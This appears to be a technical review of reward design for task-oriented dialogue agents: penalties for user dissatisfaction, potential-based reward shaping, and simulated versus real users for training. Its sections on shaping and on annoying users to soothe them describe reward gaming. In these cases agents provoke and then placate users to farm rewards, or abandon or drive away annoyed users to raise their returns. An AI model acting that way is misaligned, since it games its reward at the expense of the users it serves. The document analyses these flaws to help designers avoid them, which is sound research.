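Asking takes one more turn, which lowers the reward by 1 + 2b if the question annoys the user. At b = 2 the loss is 5 points, and the agent should ask. Asking breaks even at b = 2.5, where the loss is 6 points, and the agent should drop the question at any higher b. At b = 3, for instance, it should accept five more failures in every hundred bookings to avoid annoying users.

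The limit on b depends on how often the question annoys people. If it annoys one user in four and leaves the rest neutral, it lowers the reward by 1 + 1.25b on average, and the agent should still ask it unless b exceeds 4. The shift also lowers the limit. Without it, a question that annoys everyone would lower the reward by 1 + b, and the agent would still ask it unless b exceeded 5.

The second decision is whether to carry on when a dialogue is going badly. Say the agent needs ten more turns, each costing k points, and would then succeed with probability p. If it ends the dialogue now, it gets −40. Going on is better if

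80p − 40(1 − p) − 10k > −40,

which simplifies to p > k/12. The table gives this threshold for b = 2, assuming that the user's mood stays the same for all ten turns.

| User's mood | Reward per turn without the shift | Chance of success needed | Reward per turn with the shift | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | +1 | None | −1 | 0.08 |
| Neutral | −1 | 0.08 | −3 | 0.25 |
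| Dissatisfied | −3 | 0.25 | −5 | 0.42 |

When the user is dissatisfied and the chance of success is one in three, the shift changes the agent's best choice from continuing to giving up. So the shift removes the incentive to prolong pleasant conversations but strengthens the incentive to abandon unpleasant ones. It matters most for users who have already had the most trouble, since they are the most likely to be dissatisfied. This applies only to agents that can end a dialogue, for example by saying goodbye or by offering a poor answer and closing the request.

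The effect of a 5-point penalty also depends on the reward for success. In Shi and Yu's reward, a certainly negative turn loses the agent 5 points too, but success earns only 30 points more than failure. Without discounting, six such turns cancel that difference. An agent facing ten of them should give up even if it would certainly succeed by continuing.

### One rating at the end

Ultes and colleagues avoid setting a price for each mood by using a single rating of the whole dialogue. Their reward is

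R = −T + 5(iq − 1),

where T is the number of turns and iq is the estimated interaction quality at the last turn, from 1 to 5. A final rating of 5 brings 20 points and a rating of 1 brings none. The reward therefore ranges from 19, for a single turn with the top rating, down to −T. Ultes and colleagues chose this scale to match their baseline, which is −T plus 20 for success. They applied the same formula to users' own ratings on a six-point scale, where the highest possible reward is 24.

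Two successful restaurant dialogues from the experiment show how the two rewards differ when the agent repeats itself. In one, the agent gives its welcome message twice and asks about the price range three times. It recommends a restaurant at the seventh turn, and the final rating is 1. In the other, the agent twice asks the user to confirm her choice of food but otherwise makes steady progress, and the dialogue ends after six turns with a rating of 4.

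| Dialogue | Reward based on success | Reward based on interaction quality |
|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, final rating 1 | 13 | −7 |
| Six turns, final rating 4 | 14 | 9 |

The success reward separates them by a single point, for the extra turn, while the interaction-quality reward separates them by 16.

Counting the rating only once avoids penalising the agent several times for one mistake. But the reward then comes at the end of the dialogue, so the credit assignment problem returns.

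The formula also has no term for success, which counts only if it improves the rating, and the estimator has no information about what the user wanted. The highest-scoring dialogue would therefore be a single pleasant exchange, even if the user hadn't found a restaurant. The agents in this experiment chose among actions such as requesting, confirming and informing, so they presumably had no easy way to end a dialogue early. Ultes and colleagues suggest combining success and satisfaction in one reward, though their reason is that performance fell when speech recognition was noisy.

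### Comparing a reply with its alternatives

When the reward depends directly on the user's mood, the agent pays for bad moods that it could not have prevented. LUSTER, the system in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, reduces this problem by comparing replies. At each turn it writes six different replies to the same conversation. A user simulator reacts to each one, and the system converts the resulting emotion to +1 (positive), 0 (neutral) or −1 (negative). The score of a reply is

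(its own value − the average of all six) / (the standard deviation of all six).

The developers call this score the *emotion advantage*. One of the six replies, picked at random, then continues the conversation.

If five replies leave the user satisfied and one leaves her neutral, the neutral outcome scores −2.24 and each of the others +0.45. If the other five leave her dissatisfied instead, the neutral outcome scores +2.24. The agent therefore learns to do the best it can in each situation. If all six emotions are the same, as with a user who would be frightened after any reply, the standard deviation is zero and the system discards the comparison.

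The six scores always add up to zero, so the agent doesn't automatically gain from a pleasant turn or lose from an unpleasant one. The reward therefore needs no shift, and the agent has one less reason to abandon annoyed users.

However, the scores don't reflect how bad an outcome is. If five replies satisfy the user, the sixth scores −2.24 whether it leaves her neutral or dissatisfied, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The comparison also extends only one turn ahead. If an earlier mistake has made the user so angry that every reply annoys her, the emotion scores at the current turn don't discourage that mistake.

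Longer-term effects enter through a separate task reward of −1 per turn, +80 for success and −40 for failure. LUSTER trains one network to estimate Q, the expected return after a particular action, and another to estimate V, the expected return from the same state under the current policy. The combined reward for the reply that continues the conversation is

0.1 × (Q − V) + emotion advantage.

With the weight of 0.1, a single annoyed reaction can outweigh a large gain in the chance of success. Suppose a confirmation question is the only one of the six replies that would displease the user. Its emotion advantage is −2.24, so Q − V must exceed 22.4 before the combined reward becomes positive. Since success is worth 120 points more than failure, the question would have to raise the chance of success by roughly 19 percentage points compared with the agent's usual behaviour. Under Feng and colleagues'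 reward with b = 2, an increase of just over 4 percentage points would be enough. The comparison is rough because LUSTER's penalty depends on the alternatives, and would disappear if all six replies were annoying questions.

### A signal that leaves the best policy unchanged

All four rewards change which policy is best. That is the right result if the designer cares about dissatisfaction for its own sake and is willing to lose some successful bookings to reduce it. But if the designer cares only about bookings and values the user's annoyance as an early warning of failure, the signal should help the agent learn faster without changing the policy it finally learns.

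Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state s, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the dialogue moves from state s to state s′. This is *potential-based shaping*. Their theorem is that every optimal policy for the shaped reward is also optimal for the original one, and vice versa. They also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

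The reason is that nearly everything cancels. Over three turns the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel out. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect the choice of policy. The agent's actions influence how the dialogue ends, so the final potential can affect that choice. The theorem therefore requires the potential to be zero in every state where a dialogue ends.

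Grześ (2017) gives an example in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* of what can go wrong when end states have nonzero potentials. An agent can move to an end state worth 100 points or to one worth nothing, but the designer has mistakenly given the good end state a potential of 10 and the worthless one a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a potential of zero, the good end state brings 100 + 10γ and the worthless one 1,000γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the agent should choose the worthless one. Setting both end potentials to zero fixes the problem. The same fix applies whether a dialogue ends in success, in failure or by running out of turns, whatever the user's mood at the end.

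Klassen (2016) explains in another way why the theorem holds, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

The confirmation question shows how a raw penalty differs from shaping. With γ = 1, and leaving out the value that Feng and colleagues assign to moods, the question earns 6 points and loses 1 for the turn. A raw penalty of 6 for annoying the user brings the total to −1, so the agent should not ask the question. In the shaped version, the potential is −6 while the user is displeased and 0 otherwise. The agent loses 6 points when the question annoys her, but gets them back when her mood recovers or, if it never does, when the dialogue ends and the potential returns to zero. The question therefore still adds 5 points overall, whatever the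 size of the potential.

Shaping therefore cannot make a perfectly trained agent less irritating to users. If the best way to complete bookings involves irritating people, the agent can still be expected to do so. Only a raw penalty, or some other change to the goal, can change this behaviour.

Ultes and colleagues' reward already includes satisfaction in the goal, and shaping could give the agent that feedback earlier. With γ = 1, a designer could set the potential to 5(iq − 1) during the dialogue and to zero at the end. At each turn, the agent would then receive five times the change in the rating, plus the existing per-turn penalty. The total would differ from the original reward only by the starting potential, so the best policy would be the same, but the agent would be penalised for a drop in the rating at the turn where it happened.

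Feng and colleagues' shift does not have this protection, even though it only subtracts a constant. It subtracts b from the *reward* at each turn, which takes ten times as much from a ten-turn dialogue as from a one-turn dialogue, so it changes which dialogues are best. A result in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) implies that adding a constant to the *potential* is harmless, because it changes every dialogue's return by the same amount, whatever its length.

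### Does shaping always speed up learning?

Shaping works best when the potential is close to the return the agent can still expect. Klassen notes that if the potential were exactly the value of each state under the best policy, the shaped value of every state would be zero and learning would be easy. An estimate of satisfaction should therefore help more when it better predicts how the dialogue will turn out.

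Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, tried shaping on an agent that recommends restaurants. They trained a neural network on 18,000 simulated dialogues to produce a number at each turn that summed to the dialogue's return, and used these numbers as the potential. The agent learned faster than one with the standard reward, both in simulation and early in 400 training dialogues with people recruited online. In simulation it also learned faster than an agent with a handcrafted potential that required knowledge of the user's task. The network predicted the ordinary return (20 for success, minus 1 per turn), so the study is evidence for shaping in dialogue agents but provides little evidence about using satisfaction as a potential.

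Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps to explain why shaping affects learning but not the goal. Wiewiora proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial estimates of the action values already include the potential. Shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates, which speeds up learning if the new estimates are good and slows it if they are bad.

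A badly guessed potential can mislead an agent while it is still learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* analyses an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is more negative the further the agent is from the goal. Halfway there, the best step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5 because the episode ends and the potential jumps to zero. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the best policy does not change. But an agent that has not yet learned what follows a step forward may favour stepping into the lava.

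The same could happen with an annoyed user. If her annoyance gives the state a potential of −6, ending the dialogue immediately earns the agent 6 points. This only returns what the agent lost when she became annoyed, but early in training it may learn to end dialogues with annoyed users before it learns to avoid annoying them. With a discount factor of 0.9, it also earns 0.6 points for each turn that she stays annoyed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that single steps around a loop may bring positive shaping rewards even though no policy can raise its return by looping. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but the designer still has to check whether the agent learns that policy sooner.

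### Annoying users in order to soothe them

Rewarding the agent for improving the user's mood goes wrong if there is no penalty for worsening it. Klassen illustrates the mistake with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move, and the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. Going forward now earns 2 points and going back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point from the pair and can repeat it indefinitely. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, where the agent rode in circles around its starting point. The remedy is to subtract 3 points for every move in the wrong direction, so that the agent loses 2 points from the pair, as it did before the bonus was added.

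A dialogue agent could likewise ask a pointless question that annoys the user and then apologise, collecting a reward each time the user's mood improves. The table compares three rewards with a weight of 6 and γ = 1, leaving out the per-turn penalty for dialogue length. Each spell of annoyance lasts one turn.

| What happens to the user | Raw penalty for displeasure | Reward for improvement only | Potential-based shaping |
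|---|---|---|---|
| Content throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annoyed once, then soothed | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Annoyed and soothed three times | −18 | +18 | 0 |
| Annoyed just before the end, never soothed | −6 | 0 | 0 |

With the usual penalty of 1 point per turn, annoying and then soothing the user takes two turns and earns a net 4 points under the improvement-only reward. An agent maximising this reward would repeat the cycle as often as the turn limit allows, since annoying and soothing a user three times earns more than keeping them content throughout. A small penalty for a drop in mood may not remove this incentive. If an improvement earns 6 points and a drop loses 3, the cycle still earns 1 point after the turn penalties.

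The opposite mistake is to penalise drops in satisfaction without rewarding improvements. The agent then has no reason to annoy the user, but also no reason to apologise once the user is annoyed. A raw penalty for every turn in which the user is displeased does give the agent a reason to apologise, because each further turn of displeasure adds to the total penalty.

Among the published rewards, Feng and colleagues' shift rules out the cycle. With b = 2, a dissatisfied turn followed by a satisfied one subtracts 6 points in total, so adding the pair to a dialogue lowers the return unless it also helps to complete the task. LUSTER does reward a soothing reply when the alternatives would have left the user angry. But the emotion advantage applies only to that reply, not to the earlier one that made the user angry, which has a low score of its own.

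Shi and Yu's reward is more vulnerable to gaming. Before discounting, a turn detected as negative with certainty followed by one detected as positive with certainty earns −5 + 10 = 5 points, while two neutral turns score −2. If an agent could please users only by upsetting them first and then putting things right, the reward would encourage it to do so. Their detector almost never reported positive sentiment, so this probably did not matter in their experiment, but a better detector would make it a real risk.

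## Choosing simulated or real users for training

A dissatisfaction penalty can only teach an agent to avoid what annoys the users it trains with. Those users are nearly always simulated, because training takes so many conversations. Feng and colleagues trained each policy on 15,000 dialogues, which took about 40 hours on one graphics card, and repeated the process with six random seeds. At five minutes each, those 90,000 conversations would have taken human users 7,500 hours.

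Most simulators imitate a user who never loses patience. *Towards Emotion-Aware User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Zhang, Yin and Li, 2021) points out that such a user answers the same question twice without complaint, so the agent never gets a clear penalty for repeating it. If the reward depends on the user's feelings, a simulated user must become displeased for the same reasons as a real one and show it in what she says or does. She must also sometimes quit the conversation, as real users do when it becomes unbearable.

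### Anger by rule

Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for a user who books cinema tickets or taxis. They drew on the theory of the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins, in which emotions are reactions to events, to what others do and to objects. At each turn, the program checks for five triggers: the dialogue has gone on too long, the agent has said something irrelevant, it has said something relevant, it has repeated a question, or it has volunteered information the user wanted. Each trigger changes the strength of six emotions, by an amount that depends on the user's personality. Existing emotions also fade by a fixed fraction C, so that

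new strength = (1 − C) × old strength + effect of this turn's triggers.

Suppose C is 0.2, a user has a happiness of 0.4 and an anger of 0.1, and a repeated question adds 0.4 to her anger. Her happiness falls to 0.32 and her anger rises to 0.48, which is 60% of her total emotion. When negative emotions exceed half of the total, the user may end the dialogue, with a probability that the designer sets. Because this rule depends on shares and not amounts, a user with an anger of 0.05 and no other emotion is, oddly, as likely to leave as a furious one.

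The designer has to choose all the weights. Zhang and colleagues adjusted theirs by hand after 15 volunteers had talked to the system and recorded their own emotions at each turn. The researchers admit that this sample is too small to capture how real emotions change.

After 300 rounds of training, the cinema agent succeeded in 63.2% of dialogues with users who never left and 59.0% with users who could leave. For the taxi agent, the figures were 33.2% and 32.4%. Some drop is expected because users who leave give the agent less time to recover from mistakes, and these figures don't show whether the agent became less annoying. The simulated user's mood has no effect on her behaviour until she leaves. When Zhang and colleagues switched leaving off, users with different personalities had different moods but identical conversations. A designer can still read the mood directly from the program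 and penalise a bad one, but an estimator that reads the user's words could not detect it.

Letting simulated users leave can also reward an agent for driving them away. Under Feng and colleagues' reward, an agent can already score higher by giving up on an annoyed user when success is unlikely. If users can leave, even an agent that cannot end a dialogue itself can gain in this way. A designer who lets simulated users leave should probably penalise a walk-out more heavily than an ordinary failure.

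### Learning annoyance from labelled dialogues

*EmoUS* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-set weights with a language model trained on the labelled conversations in EmoWOZ. At each turn, the model receives the agent's latest action, the user's goal and recent actions, the turn number and a persona, which records whether the user is polite and how they feel about events such as a museum visit. It then produces an emotion, an action and a sentence, in that order, so the emotion can affect what the user says.

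Lin and colleagues measured how well EmoUS predicts the emotions that annotators assigned to real users. They used *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each label, which counts rare emotions as much as common ones. EmoUS scored 0.693 for sentiment and 0.501 for the seven emotions. Without the persona, the emotion score fell to 0.299. Feng and colleagues' later version, langEmoUS, scored 0.742 for sentiment and 0.521 for emotions. It takes the agent's actual sentence as input instead of a code for the agent's action, so brusque wording can affect the simulated user's mood.

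An average score doesn't show whether the simulated user is annoyed by the right things. Lin and colleagues examined this in 1,000 dialogues between EmoUS and an agent. The last column below gives their results converted to Feng and colleagues' emotion reward at b = 2, before the shift.

| What the agent does | User dissatisfied | User satisfied | Average emotion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a request | 4.1% | 44.4% | +0.81 |
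| Repeats the user's details back to her | 2.2% | 11.8% | +0.19 |
| Does not repeat them back | 16.6% | 11.6% | −0.10 |
| Asks for something she has just said | 11.1% | 9.7% | −0.03 |
| Ignores a request | 65.0% | 7.9% | −1.14 |
| Takes the same action twice in a row | 65.9% | 5.5% | −1.21 |

As expected, the simulated user in EmoUS reacts strongly to an agent that ignores it or gets stuck. But it reacts little when asked for something it has just said, the mistake that provoked "You already knew that!" in Shi and Yu's example. An agent trained with EmoUS would lose more reward for failing to read details back than for asking about them again. The simulator's training data may be the cause, since people often hide their annoyance from a machine and a simulator that learns from their dialogues will reproduce that restraint.

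A designer can make EmoUS more irritable by lowering the probability of a neutral emotion. Multiplying that probability by 0.9 best matched the labels for dissatisfied turns, while multiplying it by 1.5 removed emotion altogether.

Training with EmoUS, a simulated user that expresses emotions, doesn't seem to reduce task success. When tested with an older rule-based simulator, an agent trained with EmoUS succeeded in 62% of dialogues, compared with 63% for an agent trained with the rule-based simulator. When tested with EmoUS, the agents succeeded in 52% and 45% of dialogues respectively.

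Lin and colleagues left the comparison with real people to future work, but Feng and colleagues' human trial offers a rough check on the simulator langEmoUS. Their four agents succeeded in 33% to 56% of dialogues with langEmoUS, while people reported success in 80% to 92% of theirs. The two measures of success differ, and Feng and colleagues removed poor-quality human dialogues, but langEmoUS still looks much harder to serve than a person.

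### Language models that are too easy to please

The most common simulator in 2026 is a large language model instructed to play a user, and it tends to err in the opposite direction. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one agent on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle flight bookings and shop orders. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by three leading models.

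Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, help explain the gap. They asked 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language-model simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, supplied all their details at once and showed little real frustration. When the agent made a mistake, the simulators quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. The simulators also rated the agent too highly.

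Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. For reactions to errors alone, one simulator (GPT-5.1) scored 88.1, not far below the human 93.5. However, this measure compares how often people and simulators react in certain ways, not when. A simulator that got angry as often as people do, but always at the wrong turns, would get a perfect score. It would still be useless for a dissatisfaction penalty, which has to fall on the turn that caused the anger.

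A designer can test whether a simulator reproduces real users' frustration by having it talk to a deliberately bad agent. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes, with about a fifth of the tasks sent to such an agent. Good simulated users should show about the same increase in frustration with the bad agent as the participants did.

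Simulated users that say too much cause a less visible problem. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested the same agent, GPT-5.5, with seven different simulated users on 375 customer-service tasks. The agent's average task score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, depending only on which simulated user it was given. In 24.4% of the successful dialogues, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it, as when one began with its name and phone number.

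When users gave information too early, the success rate barely changed, but in successful dialogues the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls (uses of software such as a customer database) on average. Jain and Sandhu trained no agents, and a language model judged whether users had followed their instructions. It is still plausible that an agent trained with such users would get little practice at deciding which questions are worth annoying the user with, because it would seldom need to ask any.

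### Does a more realistic user produce a better agent?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training assistants that differed only in the simulator used. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Two other language models scored each finished conversation, and their average score was the reward.

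Afterwards, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original, untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user 58.1% of the time over the original and 57.3% of the time over the assistant trained with the role-playing user.

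The role-playing simulator made training look far more successful than it was. When it played the user, judges gave the original assistant 68.5 out of 100 and the assistant trained with it 88.5. The same trained assistant scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. Training against one simulator and testing against another is therefore an easy way to check whether an agent has learned something general.

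Suh and colleagues found no significant gain from using larger role-playing models to simulate users, although giving the simulated users varied personas, such as an impatient one, helped somewhat. A larger fine-tuned simulator, however, produced a better assistant. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant's win rate against the original rose from 67.9% with a simulator of 7 billion parameters to 75.0% with one of 32 billion.

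The assistants in the experiment were writing assistants, and none of the rewards penalised dissatisfaction. On the benchmark, the fine-tuned simulator gave no significant advantage in mathematics or coding, where an answer is either right or wrong. A booking is also either right or wrong, so training with realistic users may improve a booking agent's politeness more than its success rate.

Phan and colleagues' work is closer to task-oriented dialogue. They trained their simulator, MIMESIS, partly on people's own reports of why they sent each message and how they reacted to the reply. They also trained it to show 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as changing requirements midway or refusing to clarify a request. Across eight test environments, agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54 points with nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. The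 agents trained with MIMESIS did better with each of the nine, but this comparison included no real users.

### Should the simulated user also give the rating?

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, one model played the user and others judged the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulator for both roles. Before each reply, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last answer, including a rating from 1 to 5. The assistant's reward is the average rating over the conversation.

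To train the simulator, Naous and colleagues had another language model read WildChat conversations and infer what each user thought of each answer. These ratings are guesses, though the user's next message often gave some evidence.

They then trained small assistants using different simulators and reward sources, and tested them on 1,024 real requests, each with a checklist of requirements. The original assistant met 28.78% of the requirements.

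| Simulated user | Reward from an outside judge | Reward from the user's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with instructions to play a user | 39.79% | 40.52% |
| Simulator trained to write private assessments | 41.08% | 41.44% |

The differences between the two reward sources are too small to show that either is better, since results varied by similar amounts when the same assistant was retested. The clear advantage of the user's own rating is that it requires less computation. With the trained simulator, using the outside judge took 2.24 times as much.

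The trained simulator's ratings also agree somewhat better with those of real people. On 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing, the smallest version's average rating correlated at 0.38 with the users' own ratings, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size given only instructions. At the largest size, the correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.34. The users rated whole conversations, so these figures don't measure whether the simulator gives low ratings to the right turns.

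It may also help to use a separate judge, because when one model both plays the user and rates the agent, a blind spot affects both the conversation and the rating. For example, if the model doesn't treat repeated questions as a fault, the simulated user won't complain about them or give a lower rating, and the agent will never learn to stop asking them. A separate judge with different training might detect the problem.

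### What real users offer and cost

Training with real users avoids the need to model annoyance, because they become annoyed when something actually goes wrong and leave for their own reasons. But they rarely say what they feel. In the WildChat data that Naous and colleagues labelled, users criticised the assistant in 14.15% of turns and praised it in 1.26%. Users were probably dissatisfied in some of the other turns too, because people often just rephrase a request when an answer disappoints them.

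Asking for ratings produces more feedback, but much of it is noisy. Feng and colleagues had to discard contradictory ratings, such as those from people who scored one agent higher on every question but preferred the other overall. This left 456 valid ratings from 40 people, which is enough to compare finished agents but far fewer than the 15,000 dialogues used to train each policy. Users who hang up in anger are also less likely to fill in a survey, so the ratings will tend to miss the people whose opinions matter most for a penalty.

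Training with real users can also harm them. After 100 rounds of training, Zhang and colleagues' taxi agent succeeded in 3.1% of dialogues. Failures like these do no harm in simulation, but they would have left real passengers without a taxi. Using feedback from real users also does not remove the risk that an agent learns to exploit it.

Training with real users is feasible when the agent has little to learn, as with NJFun, which has a very simple state. Zhang and colleagues suggest using simulation to produce a reasonable starting policy and then improving it with real users.

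### Which users to choose

For a new service with no recorded conversations, hand-written rules let the designer know exactly why each simulated user is angry. However, the agent will learn to avoid whatever the rules penalise, even if the designer guessed wrong about what annoys people. If the task resembles those in EmoWOZ, such as booking hotels or restaurants, langEmoUS is a better choice because its reactions are learned from labelled conversations. The designer should first check how it reacts to repeated questions, and add a separate penalty for them if it barely reacts.

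A language model instructed to play a user is cheap, can handle almost any task, and is the quickest option to set up. The least expensive simulator that followed its instructions in at least 84% of Jain and Sandhu's dialogues cost about 1.75 cents per conversation, or roughly $260 for 15,000. However, the users it plays are too patient to be a good source of dissatisfaction, and Suh and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model won't fix this.

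A company with many recorded conversations can do better by fine-tuning a simulator on what its own customers wrote. This approach has the best support from tests with people, although only for writing tasks. But the recordings show how customers reacted to the old agent, and the new one will behave differently as it learns. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest starting simulated conversations from the openings of real ones, or retraining the simulator as the agent changes.

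Whichever simulator the designer uses for training, it makes sense to reserve a second one for testing and to bring in real users once the agent completes most tasks. A few hundred conversations with real users are too few to train an agent from scratch, but they can reveal complaints the simulated users never made.

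## What agents trained on user feedback learned to do

Between 2017 and 2026, researchers trained several agents on estimates of sentiment, interaction quality or emotion, mostly with simulated users. These agents tended to finish sooner and have happier users than agents trained with the standard reward. The effect on task success varied much more, from a gain of 16 percentage points to a drop of 55. Most of the experiments also changed something else, so it is hard to tell how much of any change came from information about the user's feelings.

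### Sentiment on a simulated bus line

Shi and Yu's agent had to collect a departure point, a destination and a time and then give the bus information, with only five actions to choose from. A simulated user answered each question, and noise replaced about one answer in ten to imitate faulty speech recognition. At regular intervals, Shi and Yu froze the policy and tested it on 500 dialogues. They repeated the process 20 times and averaged the results.

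| Reward | Success after 10,000 training dialogues |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4% |
| Sentiment, with random samples for unmatched turns | 93.8% |
| Sentiment, with a repetition penalty | 94.1% |
| Sentiment, with repetition and interruption penalties | 94.3% |

All three sentiment rewards beat the standard one by a statistically significant margin and made the dialogues shorter. The agent with both penalties also learned faster. After about 5,000 dialogues, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the agent with the standard reward.

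The result for random samples makes it doubtful that sentiment was the cause. Nearly two thirds of the turns had no match in the real calls, so the penalty at those turns depended on how a randomly chosen caller had behaved in an unrelated situation. This reward still improved on the standard one by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the best reward.

A random penalty can't show the agent which action annoyed the user, but it does raise the average cost of a turn, and that may be enough. With Shi and Yu's discount factor of 0.9 and a constant cost of *c* points per turn, a success at turn *n* returns

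(20 + 10c) × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 10c.

Raising *c* from 1 to 1.5 makes each turn saved worth a sixth more. Shi and Yu stop every dialogue at 15 turns, so an agent that wastes fewer turns should also fail less often. They did not train another agent for comparison with a constant penalty equal to the average sentiment penalty, so the gain may have nothing to do with the user's feelings.

Shi and Yu also tried heavier repetition penalties. Doubling the penalty from 2.5 to 5 points left the success rate about the same, but 10 points reduced it by a large margin. They explain that the heavy penalty shifted learning towards repetitions and away from the samples of real sentiment. Another possible explanation is that some repetition is necessary. When noise replaces the user's answer, the agent has to ask again, and the published rule penalises any repeated question. A 10-point penalty for a necessary repetition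 is a third of the 30 points that separate success from failure, compared with a twelfth for a 2.5-point penalty.

The experiment never measured whether users were less annoyed. Shi and Yu recorded only success and length.

The paper's best example of tactful behaviour comes from a different agent, which learned by imitating real calls, without any reward, and had the detected sentiment as an extra input. When a caller gave an unclear answer and sounded negative, this agent asked where she was leaving from and gave an example of what she could say, while an agent without the sentiment input just asked again. With the sentiment input, the agent chose the right action at every turn in 6.55% of dialogues, a small improvement on 6.05% without it. The agents trained with sentiment rewards could not have learned this tactic, because their five actions did not include alternative wordings.

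### Interaction quality as the reward

Ultes and colleagues had already gone further in 2017. They replaced the reward for success with one for estimated interaction quality and compared the two on six tasks, such as finding a hotel, a restaurant or a laptop. They trained each agent on 1,000 simulated dialogues, tested it in 100 dialogues, and repeated this three times. They also set the error rate in what the agent understood to 0%, 15% or 30%. The table shows five of the 18 combinations of task and error rate, with the success reward's result before each arrow and the quality reward's result after it.

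| Task | Noise | Success | Estimated quality (1 to 5) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 0% | 98% → 98% | 3.88 → 3.96 | 4.37 → 4.34 |
| Cambridge restaurants | 30% | 84% → 76% | 3.34 → 3.46 | 5.73 → 5.54 |
| Cambridge hotels | 0% | 97% → 96% | 3.02 → 3.32 | 5.74 → 5.79 |
| Cambridge hotels | 15% | 79% → 66% | 2.69 → 3.21 | 7.27 → 6.53 |
| Laptops | 15% | 59% → 63% | 2.12 → 2.97 | 9.04 → 6.72 |

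The quality reward led to higher estimated quality in all 18 combinations and to shorter dialogues in 16. Success was usually similar. The only statistically significant differences were in four combinations, where the quality reward led to less success.

The same estimator set the reward and scored the result, so higher estimated quality shows only that the training worked. In the hotel dialogues with 15% noise, each agent scored higher than the other on the reward it was trained on. Under the success reward (20 for success, minus 1 per turn), the agent trained on success had an average return of 8.5 and the agent trained on quality had 6.7. Under the quality reward, the agent trained on success had 1.2 and the agent trained on quality had 4.5. For users who failed to find a hotel, the success reward is presumably the better measure.

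Ultes and colleagues suggest that noise limits how satisfied users can be. If the agent keeps mishearing the user, even a successful dialogue gets a low rating. The rating then doesn't distinguish success from failure very well, so it gives the agent little incentive to succeed.

The researchers also tested the agent with people recruited online, who phoned it to find a restaurant in Cambridge. This was a more independent check because the callers gave their own ratings. The researchers trained two policies on each of three rewards: the caller's report of success, the estimated quality, and the caller's satisfaction rating. All three rewards led to about the same success rate. Callers were slightly more satisfied with the policies trained on estimated quality than with those trained on success, and slightly more satisfied still with those trained on satisfaction ratings. With two policies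 per reward and such small differences, that order could be due to chance.

The agent trained on estimated quality also repeated itself less. This is unsurprising because repeated prompts are among the estimator's inputs, but callers would notice the change.

The estimator's errors may have caused some of the drop in success in noisy conditions. When Ultes later ran simulations with a more accurate estimator, he reported higher estimated satisfaction, similar success rates and greater robustness to noise.

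Rojas-Barahona reported the largest gain in success. She used the same reward formula but estimated quality from the words of the conversation. She trained the estimator on calls about bus times, which her simulated users also asked for. When a request involved four details, such as the origin and the time, agents trained on either reward succeeded 99% of the time. When it involved six, the quality reward raised success from 81% to 97% and cut the average conversation from 11 turns to 8.9.

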